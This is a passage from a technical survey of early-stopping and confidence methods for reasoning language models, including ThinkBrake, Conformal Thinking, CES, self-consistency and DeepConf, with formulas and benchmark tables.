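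Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, look at a single token instead of a whole provisional answer. At each blank line, their software adds the closing marker and computes the entropy $H$ of the model's probabilities for the next token. This takes about as much work as generating one token. The entropy usually falls during the reasoning and levels off at about the same time as accuracy, so the rule waits for it to become steady. The software keeps a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$,

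$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha (H-M)^2,$$

with $\alpha$ around 0.2, and stops once $V$ falls below a threshold. On MATH-500 and the AIME 2025 competition, this saved 12% to 22% of tokens without lowering accuracy. A different model can supply the entropy, which helps when a service hides its token probabilities. Wang, McInerney and colleagues stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet early with a local model of 4 billion parameters.

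The entropy of an answer's first token could be low and steady while the answer is still changing. In the example, Qwen3-32B's provisional answers went from 112 to 119 to 109. If the vocabulary splits numbers into digits, all three start with the same token, "1".

### The margin between continuing and stopping

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, need no provisional answer at all. At the end of every sentence, the model gives some probability to the marker that closes its reasoning. ThinkBrake compares this with the probability of the most likely other token, $y^*$, and closes the reasoning when

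$$\ln\frac{P(y^*)}{P(\text{closing marker})} \le \tau.$$

For the Qwen3 models, Song and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.1$ on separate mathematics problems, so the reasoning ends only when the marker is at least 90% as probable as the most probable alternative. If the alternative has a probability of 0.40 and the marker 0.37, the margin is 0.08 and the reasoning ends. If the marker has a probability of 0.30 instead, the margin is 0.29 and the model continues. For Phi-4-Reasoning they chose $\tau = 2.5$, which requires the marker to be only 8% as probable as the alternative. A threshold chosen for one family of models may therefore not work for another.

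The table gives averages over four mathematics tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
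| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% |

Four of the six models kept their average accuracy but saved less than the other two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, from 77.1% to 67.2% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME 2025. DEER did slightly worse on this model, with an average accuracy of 79.0% and a saving of 21.8%.

Song and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect stopping rule could help. They stopped Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning at every sentence to get a provisional answer, then used the known answers to pick the best stopping point. Average accuracy rose by 8% and reasoning tokens fell by 72%. These figures overstate what any real rule could achieve, because the method counts a question as solved if one of many provisional answers is right, even by luck.

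### Predicting whether the answer will change

Stopping early does not reduce accuracy if the model would end with its current answer anyway, even if that answer is wrong. Some methods, such as the classifier of Datta and colleagues, therefore predict whether the answer will change instead of whether it is right. Training labels for this are also easier to produce, because they don't require knowing the right answer.

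Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, trained linear probes on the activations of three models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. At each step, a probe estimates the probability that the current answer matches the final one. The software averages this estimate over ten steps and stops the reasoning when the average passes a threshold that Wu and colleagues chose with Learn-then-Test. In one chain, a version of Llama 70B reached the right answer at step 38 of 48, with an estimate of 0.72. The estimate fell to 0.48 while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.99 when the model reached the same answer again.

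The probes saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy on questions from the same collection as the training data. But that test had only 50 questions, so each one counts for two percentage points of accuracy. The probes saved at most 20% on three other datasets. Wu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict correctness, and it was overconfident on both old and new data. They point out that a model may never solve some questions, so no amount of reasoning makes the error rate of such a probe safe.

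Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, make a similar prediction from token probabilities, without needing activations. A small classifier, ESTAR-Lite, uses how strongly the probabilities currently favour one answer, how often the leading answer has changed and whether confidence is still rising. It stops the reasoning when it estimates at least a 0.9 probability that the answer won't change. With Qwen3-8B, it cut the reasoning on two sets of medical questions from about 2,400 tokens to 549 and 419, and roughly halved it on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, AIME 2025, it fell from 70.0% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

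The full ESTAR method also trains the model to propose stopping points, which the classifier then checks. Over four test sets, its outputs averaged 1,290 tokens, compared with 4,799 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.9%. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues built the fine-tuning examples from MATH-500, one of the four test sets, and gave the model the right answers to problems it had failed. Without MATH-500, the outputs are still about 3.4 times shorter.

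### Conformal Thinking: two thresholds

The lower threshold in *Conformal Thinking*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, saves tokens on questions the model can't solve. On these, confidence may never reach the upper threshold, so the reasoning would otherwise run to the limit. If the lower threshold were constant, a chain that started above it would end only if confidence fell. Wang and colleagues therefore let it rise as the model uses up its budget of $B$ tokens:

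$$\lambda_-(t) = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega_t - sB)}}.$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the number of tokens so far, $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, $s$ is the fraction of the budget at which the threshold is halfway between them, and $c$ sets how steeply it rises. With $l = 0$, $u = 0.9$, $s = 0.5$ and $cB = 10$, the threshold is 0.07 after a quarter of the budget, 0.45 at the halfway point and 0.83 after three quarters. A chain whose confidence stays at 0.6 would end after about 57% of the budget.

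Each threshold has its own loss. If the reasoning ends at checkpoint $t$ of $T$, with score $s_t$, provisional answer $\hat y_t$ and right answer $y$, the losses are

$$\ell^+ = \mathbb{1}[s_t \ge \lambda_+]\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_t \ne y], \qquad \ell^- = \frac{\mathbb{1}[s_t \le \lambda_-]}{T-t+1}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_k = y].$$

The upper loss is 1 if the software accepts a wrong answer. The lower loss applies when the software gives up, and equals the share of the remaining checkpoints at which the model would have had the right answer.

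A limit on the lower loss can still allow the software to abandon many questions that the model would have solved. Suppose the software gives up at checkpoint 5 of 10 on a question that the model would have answered correctly only at checkpoint 10, after its full reasoning. The loss is only 1/6. If every abandoned question were like this, the software could abandon 30% of all questions and still meet a 5% limit on the average loss.

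The user sets a target for each loss. On labelled questions, the software runs the stopping rule with every available score and upper threshold, computes the average loss and adds the Hoeffding margin. From the combinations whose total is within the target, it picks the one with the least reasoning after the first right answer. It then keeps the upper threshold fixed and chooses the shape of the lower threshold in the same way, preferring rules that use less of the budget on wrong answers.

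Wang and colleagues control a loss that divides the number of errors by the number of all questions, so giving up on a question can never raise it. They warn that the lower threshold could break the upper guarantee if it removes more right answers than wrong ones, but this applies to the error rate among answered questions, not to the loss they control.

In Wang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, adding the margin kept average error rates below the targets for every score. How much the lower threshold helped depended on the proportion of questions the model could solve. With three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. With equal numbers, or three unsolvable questions for every solvable one, the upper threshold alone left many chains running to the limit, and adding the lower one saved tokens at similar accuracy. Wang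 and colleagues plot these savings without tabulating them, but a later comparison with a rival method, CES, gives numbers.

### Repeated checks and accumulating evidence

A threshold that is safe for one check can be unsafe for many. Suppose a wrong provisional answer has a 5% chance of passing at each check. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false stop in 20 checks would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Neighbouring checks on the same chain tend to give the same result, so the real figure is lower, but it still rises with the number of checks.

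Conformal Thinking accounts for this by running the whole stopping rule on each labelled question, so the measured error rate includes every check. That rate may not hold for a new model or for longer chains. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (October 2026), Lee, Han and Kim try to avoid using labelled questions. Their method, CES, gathers evidence as the chain progresses. The score that worked best for them is stability, which is the number of consecutive checks with the same answer, divided by eight and capped at 1.

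At each check, the software subtracts a slow moving average of the score from the score itself. This difference, $\phi_t$, is positive when the score is higher than it has recently been. The evidence starts at 1 and changes by

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\phi_i).$$

The formula describes a gambler who starts with one coin and bets a share $\lambda_i$ of the current money that the score will be above its average. The share is between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier checks. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.2$, the evidence grows by 10% per check and passes 20 after 32 checks.

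The software accepts the current answer once the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$. Ville's inequality limits how often this can happen by chance:

$$P\Bigl(\sup_t E_t \ge 1/\alpha\Bigr) \le \alpha \quad\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi_t \mid \text{past}] \le 0 \text{ at every check}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the software checks. This is because the condition makes the gambler's bets fair or unfavourable, so no strategy can leave the gambler with more than one coin on average. A gambler who reached 20 coins more than 5% of the time could stop there and would average more than one.

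A second evidence score, used to decide when to give up, grows when stability falls and shrinks when stability rises. If each score meets its corresponding condition, the chance that either causes a false stop is at most the sum of their limits.

The null hypothesis is the condition on $\phi_t$, that the score does not tend to exceed its own recent average. It doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is right. If a model settles on a wrong answer and repeats it, stability rises just as it would for a right answer. The null hypothesis is then false, so Ville's inequality gives no protection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the signal and not correctness, although their conclusion describes the null as "stopping is unsafe".

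They also prove a weaker bound for scores that do drift upwards. This bound is $\alpha$ multiplied by a constant that is at least the average evidence at the end of the chain. They measured values of this constant between 158 and 1,118, so even at $\alpha = 0.01$ the bound is above 1.5 and is uninformative, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

The actual error rates were much higher than $\alpha$. The table gives the share of all questions on which CES accepted a wrong answer early when full reasoning would have given the right one. The first figure in each cell is for $\alpha = 0.1$ and the second for $\alpha = 0.01$.

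| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% / 16.5% | 16.8% / 6.8% | 23.0% / 9.6% | 21.2% / 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.1% / 18.8% | 17.0% / 8.2% | 30.9% / 17.1% | 24.2% / 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.8% / 25.0% | 16.0% / 9.4% | 23.4% / 12.6% | 22.7% / 13.5% |

Lowering $\alpha$ reduces errors, but an engineer who needs a particular error rate still has to measure it on labelled questions.

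Lee and colleagues compared CES with Conformal Thinking, which they calibrated on 50 labelled questions. Both methods could accept an answer or give up. The next table gives each method's best accuracy using at most 40% and 80% of the tokens of full reasoning, including the tokens for provisional answers. "Plain cut-off" ends every chain after the same share of the budget.

| Models and data | Plain cut-off | Conformal Thinking, entropy | Conformal Thinking, stability | CES, stability |
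|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four mathematics sets | not tabulated | 39.8% / 44.5% | 39.7% / 41.5% | 51.7% / 67.7% |
| Five models, GPQA-Diamond | 44.7% / 56.8% | 45.6% / 50.6% | 46.5% / 47.3% | 52.8% / 59.4% |
| Two models, CRUXEval-O (program outputs) | 36.8% / 48.6% | 31.4% / 31.7% | 33.9% / 33.9% | 44.7% / 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, five sets | 26.1% / 48.5% | 33.4% / 34.7% | 34.0% / 36.4% | 41.6% / 53.0% |
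| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, five sets | 35.0% / 62.0% | 43.8% / 45.2% | 43.7% / 44.2% | 52.6% / 65.4% |

Most of CES's large lead here comes from abandoning fewer questions or choosing better which ones to abandon. The accuracies apparently count every abandoned question as wrong, as Wang and colleagues do. When the methods could stop early only to accept an answer, the gap on the mathematics sets nearly disappeared. At half the tokens, Conformal Thinking with entropy reached 54.5% and CES 56.7%; at 80%, they reached 68.3% and 69.0%. Full reasoning reached 72.6%, so both methods lost accuracy even when they saved only a fifth of the tokens.

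The best settings in the table also come from a sweep over many values of $\alpha$ or the error target. Someone without labelled questions wouldn't know which value to choose. At 80% of the tokens, the plain cut-off beats Conformal Thinking in every row that reports both, and trails CES by only 0.6 to 4.5 points.

These results are modest partly because the checks themselves add tokens. Lee and colleagues asked for a provisional answer at every blank line, allowing up to 24 new tokens each time. Over a complete chain, this increased the number of tokens by 45% to 85%.

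### Charging for provisional answers

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, from June 2026, includes this cost in the comparison. Suppose the software pauses after $B_0, B_1, \dots$ tokens, the provisional answers have lengths $\ell_0, \ell_1, \dots$, and the prompt has $P$ tokens. Stopping at pause $j$ then costs

$$B_j + \sum_{k=0}^{j}\ell_k + p\left[\sum_{k=0}^{j}(P+B_k) + \sum_{k=0}^{j-1}(P+B_k)\right],$$

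where $p$ is the price of an input token relative to an output token. The first sum in the brackets pays for sending the text so far to get each provisional answer, and the second for sending it again to resume the reasoning. An engine that keeps the processed text in memory can do both without resending anything, so $p = 0$. The study uses $p = 0.025$ for a service that gives a large discount on repeated text and $p = 0.25$ for one that gives none.

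In the question about Allen's age, stopping at 768 tokens after six provisional answers takes 796 output tokens, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. With a 50-token prompt, the software also has to resend 3,878 tokens. If each resent token costs 0.025 times as much as an output token ($p = 0.025$), the total cost is equivalent to 893 output tokens, which is still a saving. At $p = 0.25$, the total rises to 1,766, far more than the cost of letting the model finish. A fixed budget of 512 tokens needs only one provisional answer and costs 658 even at the higher price.

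A fixed budget is therefore the natural baseline, and the study compares a learned rule with it. The learned rule pauses at up to 14 points and uses eight features to predict whether stopping would give a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would get right. The features include the number of tokens so far, the confidence and stability of the provisional answers, and how often words such as "wait" occur. Each rule had to keep such errors to at most 5% of questions, with 95% certainty. The table gives the tokens saved at $p = 0$, first by the fixed budget and then by the learned rule.

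| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1% / 45.7% | 33.6% / 50.6% | 16.5% / 8.2% | 1.3% / 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 13.7% / 25.2% | 18.3% / 28.7% | 22.9% / 18.8% | 21.2% / 14.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% / 26.0% | 33.4% / 19.2% | 24.2% / 19.8% | 30.2% / 23.9% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 18.7% / 29.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
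| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% / 11.0% | 4.7% / 19.2% | not tested | not tested |

Averaged over the 15 settings, the learned rule saved only slightly more than the fixed budget (22.7% against 20.5%). The learned rule was clearly better for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, where its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved more with all four models. Even with full reasoning, the models get 18% to 41% of these questions wrong. Stopping early on the questions they get wrong can't lose a right answer, and a fixed budget cuts every long chain short. On GPQA-Diamond, the models sometimes find the right answer very late, so a safe fixed budget has to be long, while the learned rule can stop sooner on other questions.

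Rules based on a single score did worse. The study tested confidence, entropy, repeated answers and sudden jumps in confidence, and the software used labelled questions to choose among the four. The chosen rule saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 settings. These versions all use the same pauses and the same way of asking for answers, so they don't exactly reproduce DEER or EAT. Even so, a saving compared with full reasoning doesn't show that a score is useful, because a simple token limit may save just as much.

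A stopping rule based on activations had no clear advantage either. On Qwen3-8B, a linear classifier saved 14.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the fixed budget, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, much less than the fixed budget. The classifier used the activations of a single token at each pause, whereas Wu and colleagues average activations over whole steps, so a better probe might save more.

The learned rule's advantage depends on provisional answers being short. In the engine with $p = 0$, pausing at all 14 points added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens, because the software cut off each provisional answer at the first line break. When the study instead counted the full allowance of 48 tokens for each answer, the learned rule's saving with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K fell from 45.7% to 23.8%, below the fixed budget's 33.1%.

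Resending text has an even larger effect. For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, the learned rule with 14 pauses lost its lead over the fixed budget once $p$ reached a value between 0.026 and 0.079, depending on the setting. At $p = 0.25$, the fixed budget was better in all 15 settings. Fewer pauses help the learned rule; when the software could choose among schedules of 14, 7, 4 or 2 pauses, the rule still beat the fixed budget in eight settings at $p = 0.025$ and in two at $p = 0.25$.

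Running time on one's own hardware does not follow these prices. With Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor, response time fell roughly in proportion to the number of tokens generated. Even when the engine had to reprocess the earlier text at every pause, the learned rule took at most 4% more time per generated token than full reasoning.

The better rule also depends on the permitted loss. As the limit rose from 5% to 20% of questions, the better rule changed at least once in eight of the 15 settings. The study therefore recommends testing both rules on labelled questions from the intended task and using whichever passing rule requires less computation. With $p = 0$, this saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than using either rule in every setting.

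The learned rule also needs training data, which takes tokens to generate. In the seven settings where the rule beat the fixed budget, it took between 2,170 and 5,210 requests to save as many tokens as were used to generate the full training set, usually 500 questions. With only 50 training questions, it took between 330 and 1,480 requests, but in four of the seven settings the rule then kept less than half of its advantage over the fixed budget. These figures exclude the work of finding the right answers, which can cost more than the tokens if people label the questions by hand.

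## Agreement between sampled answers, and when to stop sampling

Software can run a model several times on the same question and compare the answers, instead of judging a single chain of reasoning. The model picks tokens at random, so the chains differ and may end in different answers. In self-consistency, also called majority voting, the software takes the most common answer. The share of samples that give this answer can serve as its confidence, so an answer that comes up in seven samples out of ten gets 70%.

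The share of samples that give the same answer estimates that answer's probability over all possible reasoning chains, unlike the token probability at the end of a single chain. An engineer can also calculate it from the model's text alone. But ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and the share can take only a few values, which limits where an engineer can set a threshold.

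### Grouping answers by meaning

Software can compare numbers and option letters directly, but open answers need a test that counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a common test, which puts two answers in the same group if a model trained to detect entailment classifies each as entailing the other. "Born in Paris" entails "born in France", but not the reverse, so these answers go into separate groups.

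Semantic entropy measures how the samples spread over the groups. If a share $p_g$ of the samples falls into group $g$, it is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the samples agree. Suppose ten samples split 6–4 on one question and 6–1–1–1–1 on another. The top answer's share is 60% both times, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first question and 1.77 for the second. By this measure, the top answer to the second question is less certain, although it leads the runner-up by five samples instead of two.

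### Why agreement can be calibrated

Base models are often well calibrated in this sense without training for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including the smallest.

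Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favourite answer a total probability $q$, summed over all wordings, and this answer is right in a fraction $\eta$ of cases. The part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-\eta \ln q - (1-\eta)\ln(1-q),$$

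which is smallest at $q = \eta$. If the model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, this part is 0.696, and lowering $q$ to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Training should therefore remove the overconfidence, provided that the correction is easy to learn. To make it, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on, so it needs to anticipate which answer it is likely to give.

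Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. They only partly proved that training finds the corrections that are easy to learn. As a further test, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted this distribution well.

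The theory gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons before answering, because it often can't anticipate the answer. Nor does it give a reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which minimises a different loss. The experimental results were largely consistent with this. Base models that reasoned about GSM8K problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder mathematics. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate good replies was better calibrated than one trained further to favour preferred replies over rejected ones.

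Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about tuned and reasoning models in 2026. They took 250 questions from each of seven mostly scientific datasets and drew ten long answers per prompt. They found that agreement was well calibrated, but that the other three methods they tested, stated confidence and the two token-based scores described earlier, were not. They see this as extending Nakkiran and colleagues' findings to long reasoning, although Nakkiran and colleagues had found miscalibration in tuned models that reason.

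Part of the conflict may come from how they measured calibration. Their summary statistic is the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. If accuracy were always 20 points above confidence, the correlation would still be perfect, so it can't detect the kind of underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found.

Müller and colleagues also appear to score every sampled judgement, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues score only the most common answer. In the Müller study, models judged each option of a multiple-choice question separately. If seven of ten samples call an option correct, those seven judgements get 70% confidence and the other three get 30%, and only one of the two groups can be right. Under this scoring, accuracy rises with confidence whenever the majority is usually right. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agreement was more informative than the other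 three scores, but weaker evidence that agreement percentages are accurate probabilities.

### Agreement on wrong answers

A model's sampled answers can agree and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured this on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89%. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of the questions with at least 80% agreement. Across twelve test settings, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was always positive but never above 0.6.

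The same level of agreement can mean something different on an easier test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), each leading model gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Most of these answers were right, but when a model missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer five times. Majority voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers.

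Tan and colleagues studied consistent errors, which they defined as errors that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes errors more consistent, so it may add to the problem.

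In Tan and colleagues' tests of four models, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but from consistent errors with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54. The lower range follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is near zero, and right answers can't have much less. P(True) did somewhat better on consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75.

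A second model can help detect a model's consistent errors because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answers and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one on Llama 3.1 8B's own activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama's consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

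### What stated confidence adds

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether stated confidence adds anything to measures taken from sampled reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B reasoned five times about each question from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, without seeing the answer options. A separate model proposed candidate answers, and another judged whether these included the right one.

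This gave three measures:

| Measure | What it uses | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How often the candidates include the right answer | 0.73 |
| Geometry | How close the reasoning text comes in meaning to a candidate, and how far the five samples agree | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | The model's rating from 0 to 100 after rereading its reasoning | 0.59 |
| All three | A weighted combination | 0.78 |

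Stated confidence added significant information to the other two measures in only six of 18 combinations of dataset, reasoning model and proposing model. However, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MedQA, it had the highest AUROC of the three measures, at 0.76.

As Boubnovski Martell and colleagues describe the coverage measure, the judge must know the right answer to look for it among the candidates. A deployed system wouldn't know the right answer, so the combined AUROC is not evidence of what such a system could achieve. Stated confidence might also add more when coverage is unavailable.

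One comparison avoids this problem by keeping the majority answer and changing only its confidence score. Replacing the vote share with the distance between the reasoning text and the candidates raised the AUROC by a median of 0.060. So the text of the samples seems to contain information about correctness that the vote share leaves out.

### When to stop sampling

If the first few samples agree, drawing 40 is usually a waste. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, check after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. Their rule uses only the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$. Let $p$ be the leading answer's share of the votes for these two if sampling went on forever. Before any samples, the rule treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After the votes,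 the probability that the leader really has the majority is

$$P\bigl(p > \tfrac12 \mid v_1, v_2\bigr) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1} p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}\,dp}.$$

After five samples that all agree, $v_1 = 5$ and $v_2 = 0$, so the probability is

$$\int_{1/2}^{1} 6p^5\,dp = 1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^6 = \tfrac{63}{64} \approx 98.4\%.$$

Other counts give:

| Votes | Probability that the leader has the majority | Stop at a 95% threshold? |
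|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 93.8% | No |
| 4–0 | 96.9% | Yes |
| 5–0 | 98.4% | Yes |
| 4–1 | 89.1% | No |
| 6–1 | 96.5% | Yes |
| 8–2 | 96.7% | Yes |

With the 95% threshold that Aggarwal and colleagues used, four identical answers are enough to stop sampling. If one of the first few answers differs, seven samples are needed.

The 98.4% is the probability that this is the model's majority answer, not that it is correct. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. Its first five samples will all give that answer in 77% of cases, and the rule will then assign it 98.4%. Further samples would only raise this figure. To estimate the chance that a unanimous answer is correct, an engineer has to measure how often such answers are right on labelled questions.

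The probability also depends on the prior. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its first four samples will agree one time in eight, and the rule will stop even though neither answer has a majority. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists newer rules whose guarantees hold whenever sampling stops. One certifies that an answer has an absolute majority and another that it is the single most common answer, but neither guarantees that the answer is correct.

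Aggarwal and colleagues tested their rule on 17 reasoning and programming datasets with models that are long out of date. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced the average number of samples from 40 to 10, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. With the weaker Vicuna-13B, whose answers varied more, it needed an average of 21.7 samples.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program that computes the answer. It can stop when the two methods agree or when one answer passes the majority test. Two different methods should be less likely to repeat the same mistake than two runs of one method, although the same model produces both answers and may misread the question both times.

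### DeepConf

Majority voting gives every chain one vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which gives more weight to chains in which the model was more confident about its tokens. DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and can score a chain by its lowest average. The offline version waits until all the chains are complete, then drops the least confident ones and weights the remaining votes by confidence.

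The online version also stops chains early. It first completes 16 chains and uses their scores to set a threshold. The strict setting uses the level that the top 10% of these chains reached, and the lenient setting uses the level that 90% reached. The software then ends any chain whose current average falls below the threshold. It stops sampling altogether when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 chains.

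The highest reported accuracy, 99.9% on AIME 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, comes from the offline version, which saves no tokens. Ordinary majority voting over 512 chains scored 97.0%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The variant that reached 99.9% scored each chain by the confidence of its last 2,048 tokens and kept the top 10%. Over 23 combinations of model and dataset, it raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%. The changes ranged from a gain of 14.3 points to a loss of 6.9, and accuracy fell where the most confident chains agreed on a wrong answer.

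The largest token saving, 84.7%, comes from the strict online version, also with gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025. Accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for majority voting over 512 chains. Much of the online saving comes from ending the sampling when the answers agree, as the results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 show:

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 512 chains | 200 | 84.8% |
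| Lenient, stopping weak chains only | 194 | 86.4% |
| Lenient, also stopping on agreement | 88 | 86.4% |
| Strict, stopping weak chains only | 140 | 89.5% |
| Strict, also stopping on agreement | 66 | 89.5% |

With the lenient setting, stopping weak chains saved 3% of the tokens, and almost all of the remaining savings came from stopping when the answers agreed. With the strict setting, stopping weak chains saved 30%. A fairer comparison would also let ordinary majority voting stop when the answers agree.

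The benefit may also depend on having many chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, with 128 chains per question, DeepConf-style scores hardly changed the majority vote unless only the top 10% of chains, about 13, voted. With 512 chains, the top 10% is about 51.

### Confidence or length

In October 2026, Mallappa tested whether DeepConf's score measures anything beyond the length of a chain. She used 8,000 chains from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16 for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Ranking chains from shortest to longest did as well as the score or better (an AUROC of 0.715 against 0.585 on MATH-500), and the score did no better than chance once she removed the effect of length.

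To remove the effect of length, she fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the length, and kept only the part of the score that the line didn't explain. The 95% intervals for the AUROC of this remainder run from 0.37 to 0.61 on MATH-500 and from 0.46 to 0.58 on GSM8K, so there could still be a small additional signal.

The length effect arises partly because the score is a minimum. If $y_t$ is the average over the window that ends at token $t$, the score of a chain with $T$ tokens is

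$$s_T = \min_{t \le T} y_t.$$

As the chain grows, the minimum of these averages can only fall or stay the same. How far it falls depends on how the token confidences fluctuate. If they varied independently, averaging 2,048 of them would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$. All the averages would then be nearly equal, and a longer chain would have almost the same minimum as a shorter one.

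In real chains, confidence drifts slowly, so neighbouring values tend to be high or low together and averaging them doesn't cancel out the variation. Suppose, for simplicity, that the averages over separate stretches of a chain are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of eight is 1.42 below. The longer chain therefore gets a lower score on average, even though the model was equally confident in both. If wrong chains also tend to be longer, the score will appear to detect errors.

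Mallappa checked this explanation with artificial signals that had the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations as the real chains but were otherwise random. From 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the artificial signals' minimum fell by 1.10 on MATH-500, compared with 0.74 for the real chains, so slow drift is enough to produce the effect. Among correct MATH-500 chains, the lowest average had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with −0.08 for the average over the whole chain.

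The explanation must be different for GSM8K. Three quarters of its chains were shorter than the window, so their score was just their average confidence, which also fell as chains got longer.

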